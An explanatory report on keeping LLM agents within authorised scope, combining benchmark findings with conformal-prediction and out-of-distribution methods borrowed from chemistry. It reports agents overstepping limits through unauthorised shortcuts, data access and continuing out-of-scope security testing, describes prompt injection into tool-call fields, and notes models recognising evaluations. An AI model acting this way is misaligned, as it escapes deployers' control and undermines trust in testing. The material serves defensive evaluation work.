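*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates of overstepping on 648 tasks that each offered a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run across eight models succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was usually unnecessary. But when a person audited 20 of the tasks, only 70% had a workable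 path within the limits. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and its rates don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

Agents most often accessed data they shouldn't have between 20% and 50% of the way through a run. They most often expanded the task, or carried on after they should have finished, between 60% and 80% of the way through. Checking only the first few actions would therefore miss many of the later violations.

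Comparing several runs of the same task may not reveal the problem either, because the runs may mostly agree with each other. Three models overstepped in more than half of their runs, and when one of them overstepped on a task at least once in four runs, it did so in about 85% of the runs on that task.

An agent can find it harder to stay within its limits when they make the goal unreachable. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 security-testing scenarios in which they could reach the goal only by crossing a stated boundary. Depending on the model, they crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. A deployer should therefore tell the agent that reporting "I can't do this within the limits" is an acceptable result.

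People can also loosen the limits by accident. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people using language models for security testing, describes a session in which the model suggested testing a network outside the authorised scope and the participant chose that option. The model treated the choice as permission and continued even after recognising that the network was not in the original scope.

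### Checks between the agent and its tools

If an agent may ignore a warning it has already seen, a company can put the check outside the model. Most software for building agents lets developers run their own code between the moment the model requests a tool and the moment the tool runs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, used this to build three *runtime checkpoints*, which run in order before an action:

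1. The program confirms that the request includes every detail the tool requires. If one is missing, the agent asks the user for it.
2. The program confirms the current state of the system, trying up to five more times if the answer is unclear.
3. For actions that commit the user to something, a separate language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user has approved this particular action. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning or instructions, so a flawed argument by the agent can't persuade it.

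If a checkpoint blocks an action, the task can continue once someone supplies the missing detail or approval, or a person can take over.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the checkpoints with seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in human resources and computer administration. In 120 of them, the agent lacked a detail, confirmation or approval that it needed. In the other 24, it had everything it needed and was supposed to act. They compared the checkpoints with no rules and with rules written only in the system prompt.

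| Model | Hazardous actions blocked: no rules | Prompt rules | Checkpoints | Authorised actions completed: no rules | Prompt rules | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 83% | 90% | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 76% | 90% | 29% | 8% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 82% | 91% | 46% | 63% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63% | 88% | 92% | 83% | 75% |

Across all seven models, the checkpoints blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and let the agent complete 75% to 92% of authorised ones. Prompt rules were much less predictable. With them, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised actions, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more authorised actions with the rules than without them.

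The comparison favours the checkpoints because the hazardous scenarios contained only the three kinds of gap that the checkpoints were built to find. There were only 24 authorised scenarios, so each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. The drop for GPT-4o is too big to be chance, but the difference between 79% and 92% could be.

The invoice company could use the same mechanism to enforce its validated scope. Before the payment tool runs, a program would compare the task with the scope statement:

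| Check before payment | €1,240 office supplies | 900-franc credit note | €2,300 invoice with a new account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the document an invoice? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it in euros? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it have 1 to 40 lines? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the bank account match the ledger? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Pay | Stop | Stop |

The program stops the €2,300 payment whether or not the model detected the conflict. It should read the account numbers directly from the invoice and the ledger, because an agent asked to supply both might copy one number twice.

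This protection covers only the tools that have checks. If the agent can also send email, it could still promise a supplier a payment or start renegotiating the cleaning contract. Tools that only look things up may need limits too, because agents in Cao and colleagues' tests often overreached by reading data early on. Writing the checks is manageable for an agent with a few tools, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that it becomes a serious burden for one with hundreds.

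Some limits are also hard to reduce to a yes-or-no check. A program can compare two account numbers, but the model that judges whether a user has approved an action has to interpret sentences like "go ahead as we discussed". Making that model stricter will block more payments that the user approved, while making it more lenient will let through more that the user didn't.

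## Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Unlike an exact match between account numbers, a distance or confidence score needs a cut-off before it can stop a payment. Chemists have mostly chosen cut-offs by custom, such as three times the average leverage, the 95th percentile of the training distances, or a Tanimoto similarity of 0.7. VEGA, a platform with more than 100 QSAR models, gives each chemical a domain index from 0 to 1 and treats values above 0.85 as high and values below 0.75 as low. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, point out that researchers usually judge such measures by whether errors grow with distance from the training data. Users can't work out from that trend alone how many errors to expect at a particular cut-off.

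In conformal prediction, the deployer first picks an error rate, such as 5%, and then uses past cases to find the cut-off that achieves it.

### A p-value for each request

The company with the IT support agent could apply the method to its 500 tested requests as follows:

1. Choose a score that is higher for stranger requests, such as the average distance to the five nearest tested requests.
2. Set aside 99 of the 500 requests at random as *calibration tasks*, and keep the other 401 as the reference from which to measure distances.
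3. Calculate the score of each calibration task.
4. Calculate the score of the new request and convert it to a *p-value*:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

5. Flag the request if p is 0.05 or less.

Here n is the number of calibration tasks. If 3 of the 99 score at least as high as the new request, p is 4/100, or 0.04, and the company flags it. If 20 do, p is 0.21 and the agent goes ahead.

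If the new request is in scope and exchangeable with the calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five highest. Ties can only lower that chance. The calibration tasks must be separate from the reference tasks, because a task measured against a set that includes itself has a neighbour at distance zero. Its score would be too low, and ordinary new requests would look unusual by comparison.

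The number of calibration tasks limits how strict the test can be. With 19 tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, so at the 5% level the company flags a request only if it scores higher than all 19. With 18, the smallest is about 0.053, so a test at the 5% level can never flag anything. A test at the 1% level needs at least 99 tasks.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits false alarms to at most 5% of in-scope requests on average, whatever score the company uses and however that score is distributed. It does not ensure that the company will catch out-of-scope requests. If the company scored requests with random numbers, it would still flag only 5% of in-scope requests, but it would also catch only 5% of out-of-scope ones.

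Whether conformal prediction catches out-of-scope tasks depends on the score used. The transfer between departments fell in the gap between two groups of tests. Its nearest-neighbour distance would be larger than that of every calibration task, so its p-value would be 0.01. Its Mahalanobis distance was 0, so with that score its p-value would be 1.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the calibration sets a company might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) warns that a company with an unlucky set may have too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. If many companies each drew 99 calibration tasks, about 95% of them would have a false-alarm rate between 2% and 10%. With 999 tasks each, the range would be about 4% to 6%. Bates and colleagues derive stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of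 companies, such as 90%, but a stricter test can miss more outliers.

Bates and colleagues also study testing many requests at once. A company doing this may care less about the false-alarm rate than about the share of its flags that are wrong, since someone has to review each one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method, limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged requests. It sorts m requests by p-value and flags the k lowest, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is no more than k/m times the target share. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, even though these are not independent of each other.

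However, it requires a lot of calibration data. Suppose a company has 1,000 requests and wants at most 10% of its flags to be false alarms. With 99 calibration tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure can flag requests with that p-value only if there are at least 100 of them. If only 20 requests are out of scope, it will probably flag nothing. With 999 calibration tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure can flag requests with that p-value if there are at least ten.

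Another common method, Fisher's combination test, pools the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that it can raise too many false alarms here, because one unrepresentative calibration set shifts every p-value in the batch. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set and both are large, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

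### Prediction sets as an alternative to the applicability domain

Chemists mostly apply conformal prediction to the model's answer. For each possible label, they calculate a p-value that measures how unusual the chemical would be if that label were correct. The labels whose p-values are above the chosen error level form a *prediction set*.

Suppose a chemical has a p-value of 0.35 for "toxic" and 0.04 for "non-toxic".

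| Error level | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 3% | Toxic and non-toxic |
| 20% | Toxic |
| 40% | Empty |

If the chemical is exchangeable with the calibration chemicals, a set at the 20% level contains the right label with at least 80% probability. A set with both labels always counts as correct, and an empty set as an error.

For a quantity such as a lethal concentration, the result is an interval around the prediction. With 99 calibration chemicals and an error level of 10%, the interval extends in each direction by the 90th smallest calibration error. *Beyond Heuristics* also uses intervals whose width varies:

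interval = ŷ(x) ± q · σ(x)

where ŷ(x) is the prediction for chemical x, σ(x) is a second model's estimate of how large the error is likely to be, and q is the calibrated multiplier. A bad estimate of σ makes the intervals unnecessarily wide in some places, but they still contain the true value at the promised rate overall.

*Introducing Conformal Prediction in Predictive Modeling* (Norinder, Carlsson and colleagues, 2014) brought the method to QSAR. According to Cortés-Ciriano and Bender, Norinder and colleagues applied it to random forests on ten public data sets. Users could choose an error level to suit the decision and read the model's uncertainty from the size of the prediction set, without needing a separate boundary with an arbitrary cut-off.

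Some later papers treat the prediction sets as a full replacement for the domain. *Predicting Aromatic Amine Mutagenicity with Confidence* takes a set with both labels to mean that the chemical is inside the domain but the model can't classify it, and an empty set to mean that the chemical is outside the domain. *Predicting Off-Target Binding Profiles With Confidence Using Conformal Prediction* relates the size of the prediction region to the strangeness of the molecule. *Beyond Heuristics* provides some evidence for this link. In that paper, 80% of 52 VEGA models had wider intervals for chemicals with a lower domain index, although the index wasn't used in the calibration. The median rank correlation was a modest −0.33.

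But an empty set is an unreliable sign that a chemical is out of domain. With the same model, the chemical in the table has an empty set at the 40% level but not at the 20% level. A small set can also be wrong. Suppose someone calibrates the fish equation on chemicals that act by narcosis and gets an interval of ±0.64 log units. Acrolein would get an interval as narrow as 1-octanol's, but its measured toxicity is more than 5 log units from the prediction. The guarantee doesn't apply to acrolein because it isn't exchangeable with the calibration chemicals, and a user couldn't tell this from the interval.

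Other chemists therefore use the two methods together. *ProQSAR*, a software package, flags molecules beyond a percentile of the training distances and separately calculates a conformal interval for every molecule. Hosni and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates are usually less reliable outside the domain. This supports combining the methods, because their uncertainty estimates for predicted quantities came from conformal prediction. A deployer has the same reason to keep a separate novelty check, because it can show when a conformal guarantee about the agent's answers may not apply.

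### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The assumption of exchangeability affects the two uses of conformal prediction differently. When a company tests whether a request is in scope, only the in-scope requests need to resemble the calibration tasks. But a guarantee that the agent's answer is right requires the new request itself to resemble them, which is in doubt when the request is unfamiliar.

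Even the scope test can go wrong if ordinary requests change or if the calibration tasks were never typical of them. If IT staff wrote the 99 calibration tasks in complete sentences, hurried messages from real users may all get low p-values. This problem is inherent in drug discovery. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender report that exchangeability failed when a model trained on inactive molecules had to predict active ones, which are the molecules chemists are looking for.

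*Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction* (Morger, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) measured how error rates changed across Tox21, a collection of about 10,000 chemicals tested for 12 kinds of biological effect and released in three parts. With the permitted error rate set at 20%, models calibrated on the first part were wrong on 17% of held-out chemicals from the same part and 31% of chemicals from the last part. Some of the increase may have come from how the researchers combined 20 predictors for each model, because a different way of combining them lowered the 31% to 27%.

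They tried two remedies using the small middle part, about 250 chemicals for each effect. Adding these chemicals to the training data and retraining cut the error to 23%. Using them as the new calibration set, without retraining, cut it to 21%, but the share of chemicals with a single label fell from 72% to 51%. When they used half of the last part as the calibration set, the error on the other half was 18%.

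In *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* (2022), Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger changes. They trained models for 12 protein targets on older publications and tested them on newer ones. They also trained two models on public data, one for liver damage and one for chromosome damage in mice, and tested them on chemicals from the company BASF. The error level was again 20%, so about 80% of the sets should contain the right label. Each figure averages the results for active and inactive chemicals.

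| Test data | Sets with the right label | Sets with a single label | Single labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 targets, same period | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| 12 targets, newer chemicals | 56% | 83% | 65% |
| 12 targets, newer chemicals, recalibrated | 77% | 73% | 67% |
| Liver, public data | 81% | 81% | 77% |
| Liver, BASF data | 47% | 89% | 43% |
| Liver, BASF data, recalibrated | 82% | 38% | 49% |
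| Chromosomes, public data | 82% | 79% | 77% |
| Chromosomes, BASF data | 50% | 94% | 49% |
| Chromosomes, BASF data, recalibrated | 74% | 40% | 39% |

On BASF's chemicals, the models made more single-label predictions than before, and about half of these were wrong. The chromosome model gave every active chemical a single label, "inactive". A domain check based on the size of the prediction sets would have placed these chemicals well inside the domain.

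Recalibration restored most of the promised coverage, but mainly by giving more chemicals both labels. The remaining single labels were hardly more accurate, and for chromosome damage they were less accurate. Morger and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that a new calibration set doesn't change the applicability domain of the underlying model. Extending the domain requires new training data.

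Recalibrating a scope detector on recent requests can make it accept tasks the agent was never tested on. Suppose the invoice company starts receiving credit notes and, to reduce flags, replaces its calibration tasks with last month's requests. The detector will soon accept credit notes as normal, although nobody has tested the agent on them. The company should add a new kind of task to the calibration set only after testing the agent on enough examples to extend the validated scope.

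### Weighting the calibration tasks

Sometimes the mix of tasks changes but the tasks themselves don't. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for this with *weighted conformal prediction*. Each task gets a weight, w, equal to how common such tasks are now divided by how common they were in the calibration set. The p-value becomes

p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration tasks scoring at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration tasks)

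where x is the new task. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary p-value. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generating candidate molecules, uses weighted p-values that have the same property.

Suppose the invoice company has 99 calibration invoices, of which 9 are long, but half of this month's invoices are long. Long invoices get a weight of 0.5/(9/99), or 5.5, and short ones get 0.5/(90/99), or 0.55. Three calibration invoices, all long, score at least as high as a new long invoice. The new invoice's ordinary p-value is 0.04, but its weighted p-value is (5.5 + 16.5)/(5.5 + 99), or 0.21, so the company no longer flags it just for being long when long invoices have become common.

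The method needs good estimates of the weights, which the company would have to make from a sample of recent requests. It can correct for a changed mix of tasks only if the calibration set contains every kind of task that now occurs. The invoice company's tests included no credit notes, so calculating the weight for a credit note would involve dividing by zero. As the weight of a new task grows, its p-value approaches 1 for every possible answer, so the prediction set ends up including all of them and provides no evidence about which is correct.

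Guarantees about answers also require the relationship between a task and its right answer to stay the same. The researchers suspect that this relationship changed in the liver data. BASF's chemicals covered much the same range of structures as the public ones, but the public and in-house results came from different tests and species, so the same chemical could have a different label in each dataset. Weights based on structure would not have corrected these differences in labels.

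### Separate thresholds for each type of task

An overall rate can hide large differences between types of task. Suppose 80% of the IT support agent's requests are password resets and 20% are for new-employee accounts. If the detector wrongly flags none of the resets and a quarter of the account requests, its overall false-alarm rate is 5%, but the staff who set up accounts will find it unusable. In *Beyond Heuristics*, prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so for 99.2% of chemicals with a high domain index and 88.8% of those with a low one.

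A company can instead calibrate each type of request separately, comparing account requests only with other account requests. The 5% limit then applies to each type. Chemists call this *Mondrian* conformal prediction and often use it to treat toxic and non-toxic chemicals separately.

Calibrating each type separately requires more data. Each type needs at least 19 calibration tasks for a 5% test and 99 for a 1% test, so a company with ten types needs at least 190 or 990 in total. With so few tasks per type, the actual rates will also vary widely around the target. Rare types may never reach the minimum. Morger and colleagues note that a class with eight calibration chemicals allows only nine p-values, the lowest being 1/9, or 11%.

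The company also has to define the types in advance. A credit note belongs to none of the tested types, so it has no threshold of its own, and the company should flag it for that reason alone.

### Language models that abstain

*Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, was an early use of conformal prediction with language models in robotics. A language model proposed several possible next steps for a robot as multiple-choice options, and conformal prediction selected the plausible ones. If only one remained, the robot carried it out, and if several did, it asked a person. The method controls the chance that the selected options include a correct one.

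Open-ended tasks have no fixed list of options. Researchers can sample several answers from the model and treat those as the options, but the right answer may not be among them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that if the samples contain the right answer for only 85% of calibration questions, for instance, no prediction set drawn from them can reach 90% coverage.

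Their own method doesn't build sets. The user chooses how often the model should answer, and the method uses calibration questions to find the uncertainty cut-off that produces that rate. It then calculates a lower limit for the chance that an answer is correct. Leaving out a small correction for the number of calibration questions, the limit is

share of correct answers kept × model's accuracy / share of questions answered

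Suppose a model is right on 60% of all questions. If it answers only the half with the lowest uncertainty, and these include 70% of the questions it would get right, the limit is 0.7 × 0.6/0.5, or 84%.

Xu and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions, including general knowledge, science and mathematics. With a new uncertainty score based on the model's internal activity, an average of 75.0% of the answers were correct, more than with any other score they tried. But the calculation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as exact. If the 60% came from 100 questions, the true accuracy could easily be 50%, and the limit would then be 70% instead of 84%.

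*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) controls the error rate among accepted answers directly, which is closer to what a deployer wants. For each possible cut-off, the method counts the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It chooses the most permissive cut-off whose limit is below the target.

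Suppose a cut-off accepts 400 calibration answers and 12 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 3%. The exact Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.8% on the true error rate, so the cut-off meets a 5% target. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula, gives a limit of 9.1%, so the cut-off fails. Even with no errors, the exact method needs 59 accepted answers to support a 5% target and 299 to support a 1% target.

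Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on two sets of questions, using semantic entropy as the uncertainty score. The table shows the exact method's results for three of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a target of 10%. The researchers split the questions into calibration and test sets in 100 different ways.

| Model | Error rate on all questions | Splits with no usable cut-off | Error rate on accepted answers | Questions answered |
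|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 0 of 100 | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 0 of 100 | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 66 of 100 | 8.0% | not reported |

With a target of 5%, the method found no usable cut-off for Vicuna-7B in any split. This is useful to a deployer because it shows that the model and its uncertainty score can't meet that target.

When someone tries many cut-offs and keeps the most permissive one that passes, one of them may pass by luck. To correct for this, the proof divides the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of cut-offs. With 100 cut-offs, an error-free model would need 149 accepted answers, instead of 59, to support a 5% error target. Dong and Shinnou left this correction out of their experiments, arguing that the error rate changes fairly steadily with the cut-off. Average error rates still stayed below the target in nearly every case,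 but a deployer who wants the proven guarantee should include the correction.

### Limits for each part of a tool call

Some details of an agent's tool calls have much higher stakes than others. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Text from these sources may legitimately influence the body of an email the agent writes, but it should never determine which account receives a payment.

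A limit on the average error can still allow a high error rate in the fields that matter most. In one study's data, these fields, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation occurs in them, an overall limit of 1% allows a violation rate of about 8% among them.

Rahman and colleagues therefore give each role, such as target, credential or content, its own limit. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced a field, and the agent may use the field if the score is below the threshold for its role. For each role, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

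(violations allowed through in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of calibration fields with that role. The quantity they control is the share of all fields in a role that an attacker has changed and the method has let through.

The calibration data contained between 145 and 531 target fields, depending on the model, which was enough for a 1% limit. The data included at most 22 credential fields, and the smallest limit they could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The researchers pooled credentials with two other high-risk roles, so the guarantee applies to the pool and not to credentials alone.

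They tested the method on recorded runs of six models. The table compares it with no defence and with two alternatives.

| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are stopped | Tasks completed if flagged values are restored | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold on each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
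| Conformal limit on the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Limits for each role stopped every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Restoring a flagged field to a trusted value recovered much of the loss. Because these were recorded runs, an agent could not try another approach after the method blocked a call.

The role-specific thresholds also stayed within a 2% limit in all eight tests with new models or new kinds of attack, without recalibration. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover those tests, because the new fields weren't exchangeable with the old ones. Fixed thresholds for each role did equally well without the conformal correction, so using a separate threshold for each role seems to explain the result. After recalibration on the new data, the conformal thresholds stayed within the limit in 97.5%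 of cases, compared with 89.4% for the fixed ones.

Rahman and colleagues give an upper bound on how much a threshold's error rate can rise without recalibration. If no event is more than 10 percentage points more or less likely in the new data than in the old, a threshold set to limit errors to 2% will have an error rate of at most 12%. A company rarely knows the size of that difference, so it usually has to collect new labelled examples anyway.

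Recalibration can keep the violation rate at the promised level even when the detector has stopped working. When the attacker's exact words no longer appeared in the text, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.39, worse than guessing. The recalibrated method still let through violations in only 0.04% of target fields, but it blocked or changed 84% of the harmless ones.

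## Testing whether the detector works

A detector can stay within its promised error limit and still be useless, for example when it blocks 84% of harmless fields. Before relying on a detector, a company should find out whether the agent fails more often on flagged tasks than on others, and how many of the tasks it blocks the agent would have done correctly. To measure either, the company has to let the agent attempt the flagged tasks in a copy of its systems, because otherwise their outcomes are unknown.

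### Failure rate against acceptance rate

Suppose the invoice company collects 400 recent requests of every kind and has the agent attempt them all in a copy of the ledger. The agent fails on 60 of them, or 15%. The company then sorts the requests by novelty score and calculates what would have happened at several cut-offs. The figures in this table are invented.

| Acceptance rate | Accepted tasks that fail | Flagged tasks that fail | Good tasks lost, out of 340 |
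|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 of 400 (15%) | none flagged | 0 |
| 90% | 38 of 360 (11%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 18 (5%) |
| 75% | 22 of 300 (7%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 62 (18%) |
| 50% | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 150 (44%) |
| 25% | 4 of 100 (4%) | 56 of 300 (19%) | 244 (72%) |

The company plots the acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the failure rate among accepted tasks on the vertical axis. Machine-learning researchers call the result a *risk–coverage curve*. A detector that flagged tasks at random would produce a flat line at 15%. A perfect one would flag the 60 failures first, so its curve would stay at zero up to an acceptance rate of 85%. The company's detector is between the two, and its first flags are the most useful. Lowering the acceptance rate from 100% to 90% stops 22 failures but also flags 18 good tasks, while lowering it from 50% to 25% stops only 6 more failures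 and flags another 94 good tasks.

The curve counts failures, so it doesn't show whether the detector recognises untested work. If the detector flags a credit note that the agent happens to process correctly, the table counts the flag as a good task lost, even though the tests never covered credit notes. The company should also record which requests match its scope statement and calculate a separate AUROC for detecting those that don't.

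Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that the two results can differ widely for image classifiers. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an average AUROC of about 0.90. But its AUROC for separating the network's mistakes on familiar images from its correct answers was 0.50, no better than guessing. The network's highest class probability was much better at finding mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.85, but its AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones was only 0.68.

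### Splitting the test data

Splitting records at random into reference tasks and test tasks can make a detector look more accurate than it is. A supplier's March and April invoices may be nearly identical, and a random split can put one among the reference tasks and the other in the test. Nearly every test invoice will then look familiar. Once the detector is in use, new suppliers and layouts will probably cause more false alarms than there were in the test, and the agent may also fail on more of the tasks the detector accepts.

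Chemists deal with this by holding out the compounds that a laboratory made later, or whole structural families. Sheridan (2013) found that splitting by date gives an estimate of a QSAR model's accuracy closer to the accuracy of true predictions about future compounds. Other ways of choosing the held-out compounds can make the estimate too high or too low, so the hardest split isn't necessarily the most realistic. A company can choose between similar splits for its agent:

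| What the company holds out | Counterpart in chemistry | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random invoices | Random compounds | Performance on more of the same work |
| The latest three months of requests | Compounds made later | The effect of ordinary change |
| A whole task type, such as credit notes | A structural family | Whether the detector notices a new kind of work |
| A whole benchmark, or another department's requests | Data from another laboratory | Whether the detector works in a different setting |

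The last split matters because a detector may have learned patterns specific to one benchmark. The features that Krsteski and Meyer used to predict task difficulty lost nearly half their correlation with it on unseen benchmarks. A random split would have hidden this drop.

The company has to exclude a held-out task type from every earlier step. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes image tests in which researchers label a class as unfamiliar even though the detector was fitted on data that included it. The score may then reflect this contamination instead of the detector's quality. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it tested the detector on credit notes while its reference tasks still included some.

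Tuning can cause a similar problem. If the company adjusts the detector until it catches credit notes, it should test the detector on something else, such as invoices in foreign currencies.

Even a split by date uses old records, and the company may already know what is in them. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* calls for testing models on new cases as well as past ones, and warns that developers often skip the new cases. The invoice company could run the detector on live requests for a month and record its flags without acting on them, while staff continue to make the payments.

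Recent models also often recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. An agent that is more careful when it suspects a test may fail more often in real use than in the test, so the company should keep checking outcomes after the test ends.

### Near and far test sets

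A detector that catches requests to renegotiate a contract may still miss credit notes, so the company needs to test it on both. Image researchers call these kinds of test sets *far* and *near*, respectively. By 2023 they had published more than 100 papers on out-of-distribution detection in about six years. But they had tested their methods so inconsistently that it was unclear which ones worked, according to OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023).

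OpenOOD tests every method on the same images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks, the near sets contain other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. OpenOOD also sets aside categories for tuning, because some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images. The table shows AUROC for four of the 40 methods that *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares.

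| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH, which removes and rescales some of the network's internal signals | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method was the best on every benchmark. Of these four, ASH was the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. All four did worse on the near sets, and Zhang and colleagues found that progress on near sets had been slower, perhaps because earlier researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far ones. The gap on ImageNet is large partly because they sorted its test sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors. They sorted the CIFAR-10 sets by content, and the gap there is much smaller.

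An AUROC can also make a detector sound more useful than it is. *RankOOD* (2025) lists false-alarm rates for detectors set to catch 95% of unfamiliar photographs. When the detector used the highest class probability as its score, the rate was 35% on far sets and 55% on near ones, so catching nearly all the near cases would have meant flagging more than half of the familiar images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds "extreme" test sets because some detectors have trouble with very strange inputs, which researchers often assume are the easiest to detect.

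OpenOOD also includes unusual images of familiar objects, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. A good detector should accept these, but when Zhang and colleagues added them to the familiar images in ImageNet, the near-set AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. The invoice company should likewise include crooked scans and unusual layouts among its in-scope test cases, or it will underestimate how often the detector raises false alarms.

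Changing the model can change which detector works best. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training. The pairing of detector and version explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Detection tended to be slightly worse on versions that were more accurate than the standard one. A company that uses a confidence measure should therefore repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model. A novelty measure that uses only the task's features would give the same scores after an update, but the agent might fail on different tasks.

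For the invoice agent, the near set could include credit notes, invoices in Swiss francs and invoices with changed bank details. The company could build these by changing one detail of an ordinary invoice, much as Liu and colleagues did for their paired tasks. The far set could include the cleaning contract and requests to plan staff holidays. The company should report the two results separately. If a test had 90 far requests and 10 near ones, a detector could score 90% while missing every near request, and those are the requests most likely to lead to a wrong payment.

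### When out-of-scope requests are rare

Test sets usually contain many more out-of-scope requests than a deployed agent receives, which makes flags look more reliable than they will be. If a detector catches a share c of out-of-scope requests and has a false-alarm rate f, and a share s of all requests are out of scope, then

share of flags that are right = c·s / (c·s + f·(1 − s))

Suppose the detector catches 80% of out-of-scope requests with a 5% false-alarm rate. For every 1,000 requests, the company can expect:

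| Share of requests out of scope | Out-of-scope requests flagged | In-scope requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

If half the test set is out of scope, the company would expect 94% of flags to be right. If only 1% of real requests are out of scope, about six in seven flags will be false alarms, and staff may stop taking them seriously. For half the flags to be right when 1% of requests are out of scope, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.8% while still catching 80% of out-of-scope requests.

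Before the agent is in use, the company can't know what share of requests will be out of scope. It can estimate this share later by having someone check a random sample of all requests. A sample of only flagged requests would not work, because it would leave out the out-of-scope requests the detector missed.

### How many test tasks are enough

A short run of successes on accepted tasks is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the agent's true failure rate is 5%, it has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure. For 20 tasks, that chance is 36%, so a perfect result could easily be luck. A company that wants to claim a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence needs at least 59 accepted tasks without a failure, because 59 is the first n at which the chance falls below 5% (to 4.8%). Dong and Shinnou's method has the same minimum. At this confidence level, the number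 of tasks needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate.

If one accepted task fails, the company needs 93 accepted tasks to make the 5% claim, and if two fail, it needs 124. It should choose the number in advance, because adding tasks until the result looks good makes the claim too easy to reach. It should also plan for more than the minimum, because an agent with a true failure rate of 2% should pass but has only a 30% chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure.

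These numbers apply to accepted tasks drawn at random from the work the company wants to make a claim about. If the detector accepts 75% of requests, the company needs about 79 requests to get 59 accepted ones. To make separate claims about short and long invoices, it needs 59 accepted invoices of each kind. Running the same invoice 59 times would show only how reliably the agent handles that invoice.

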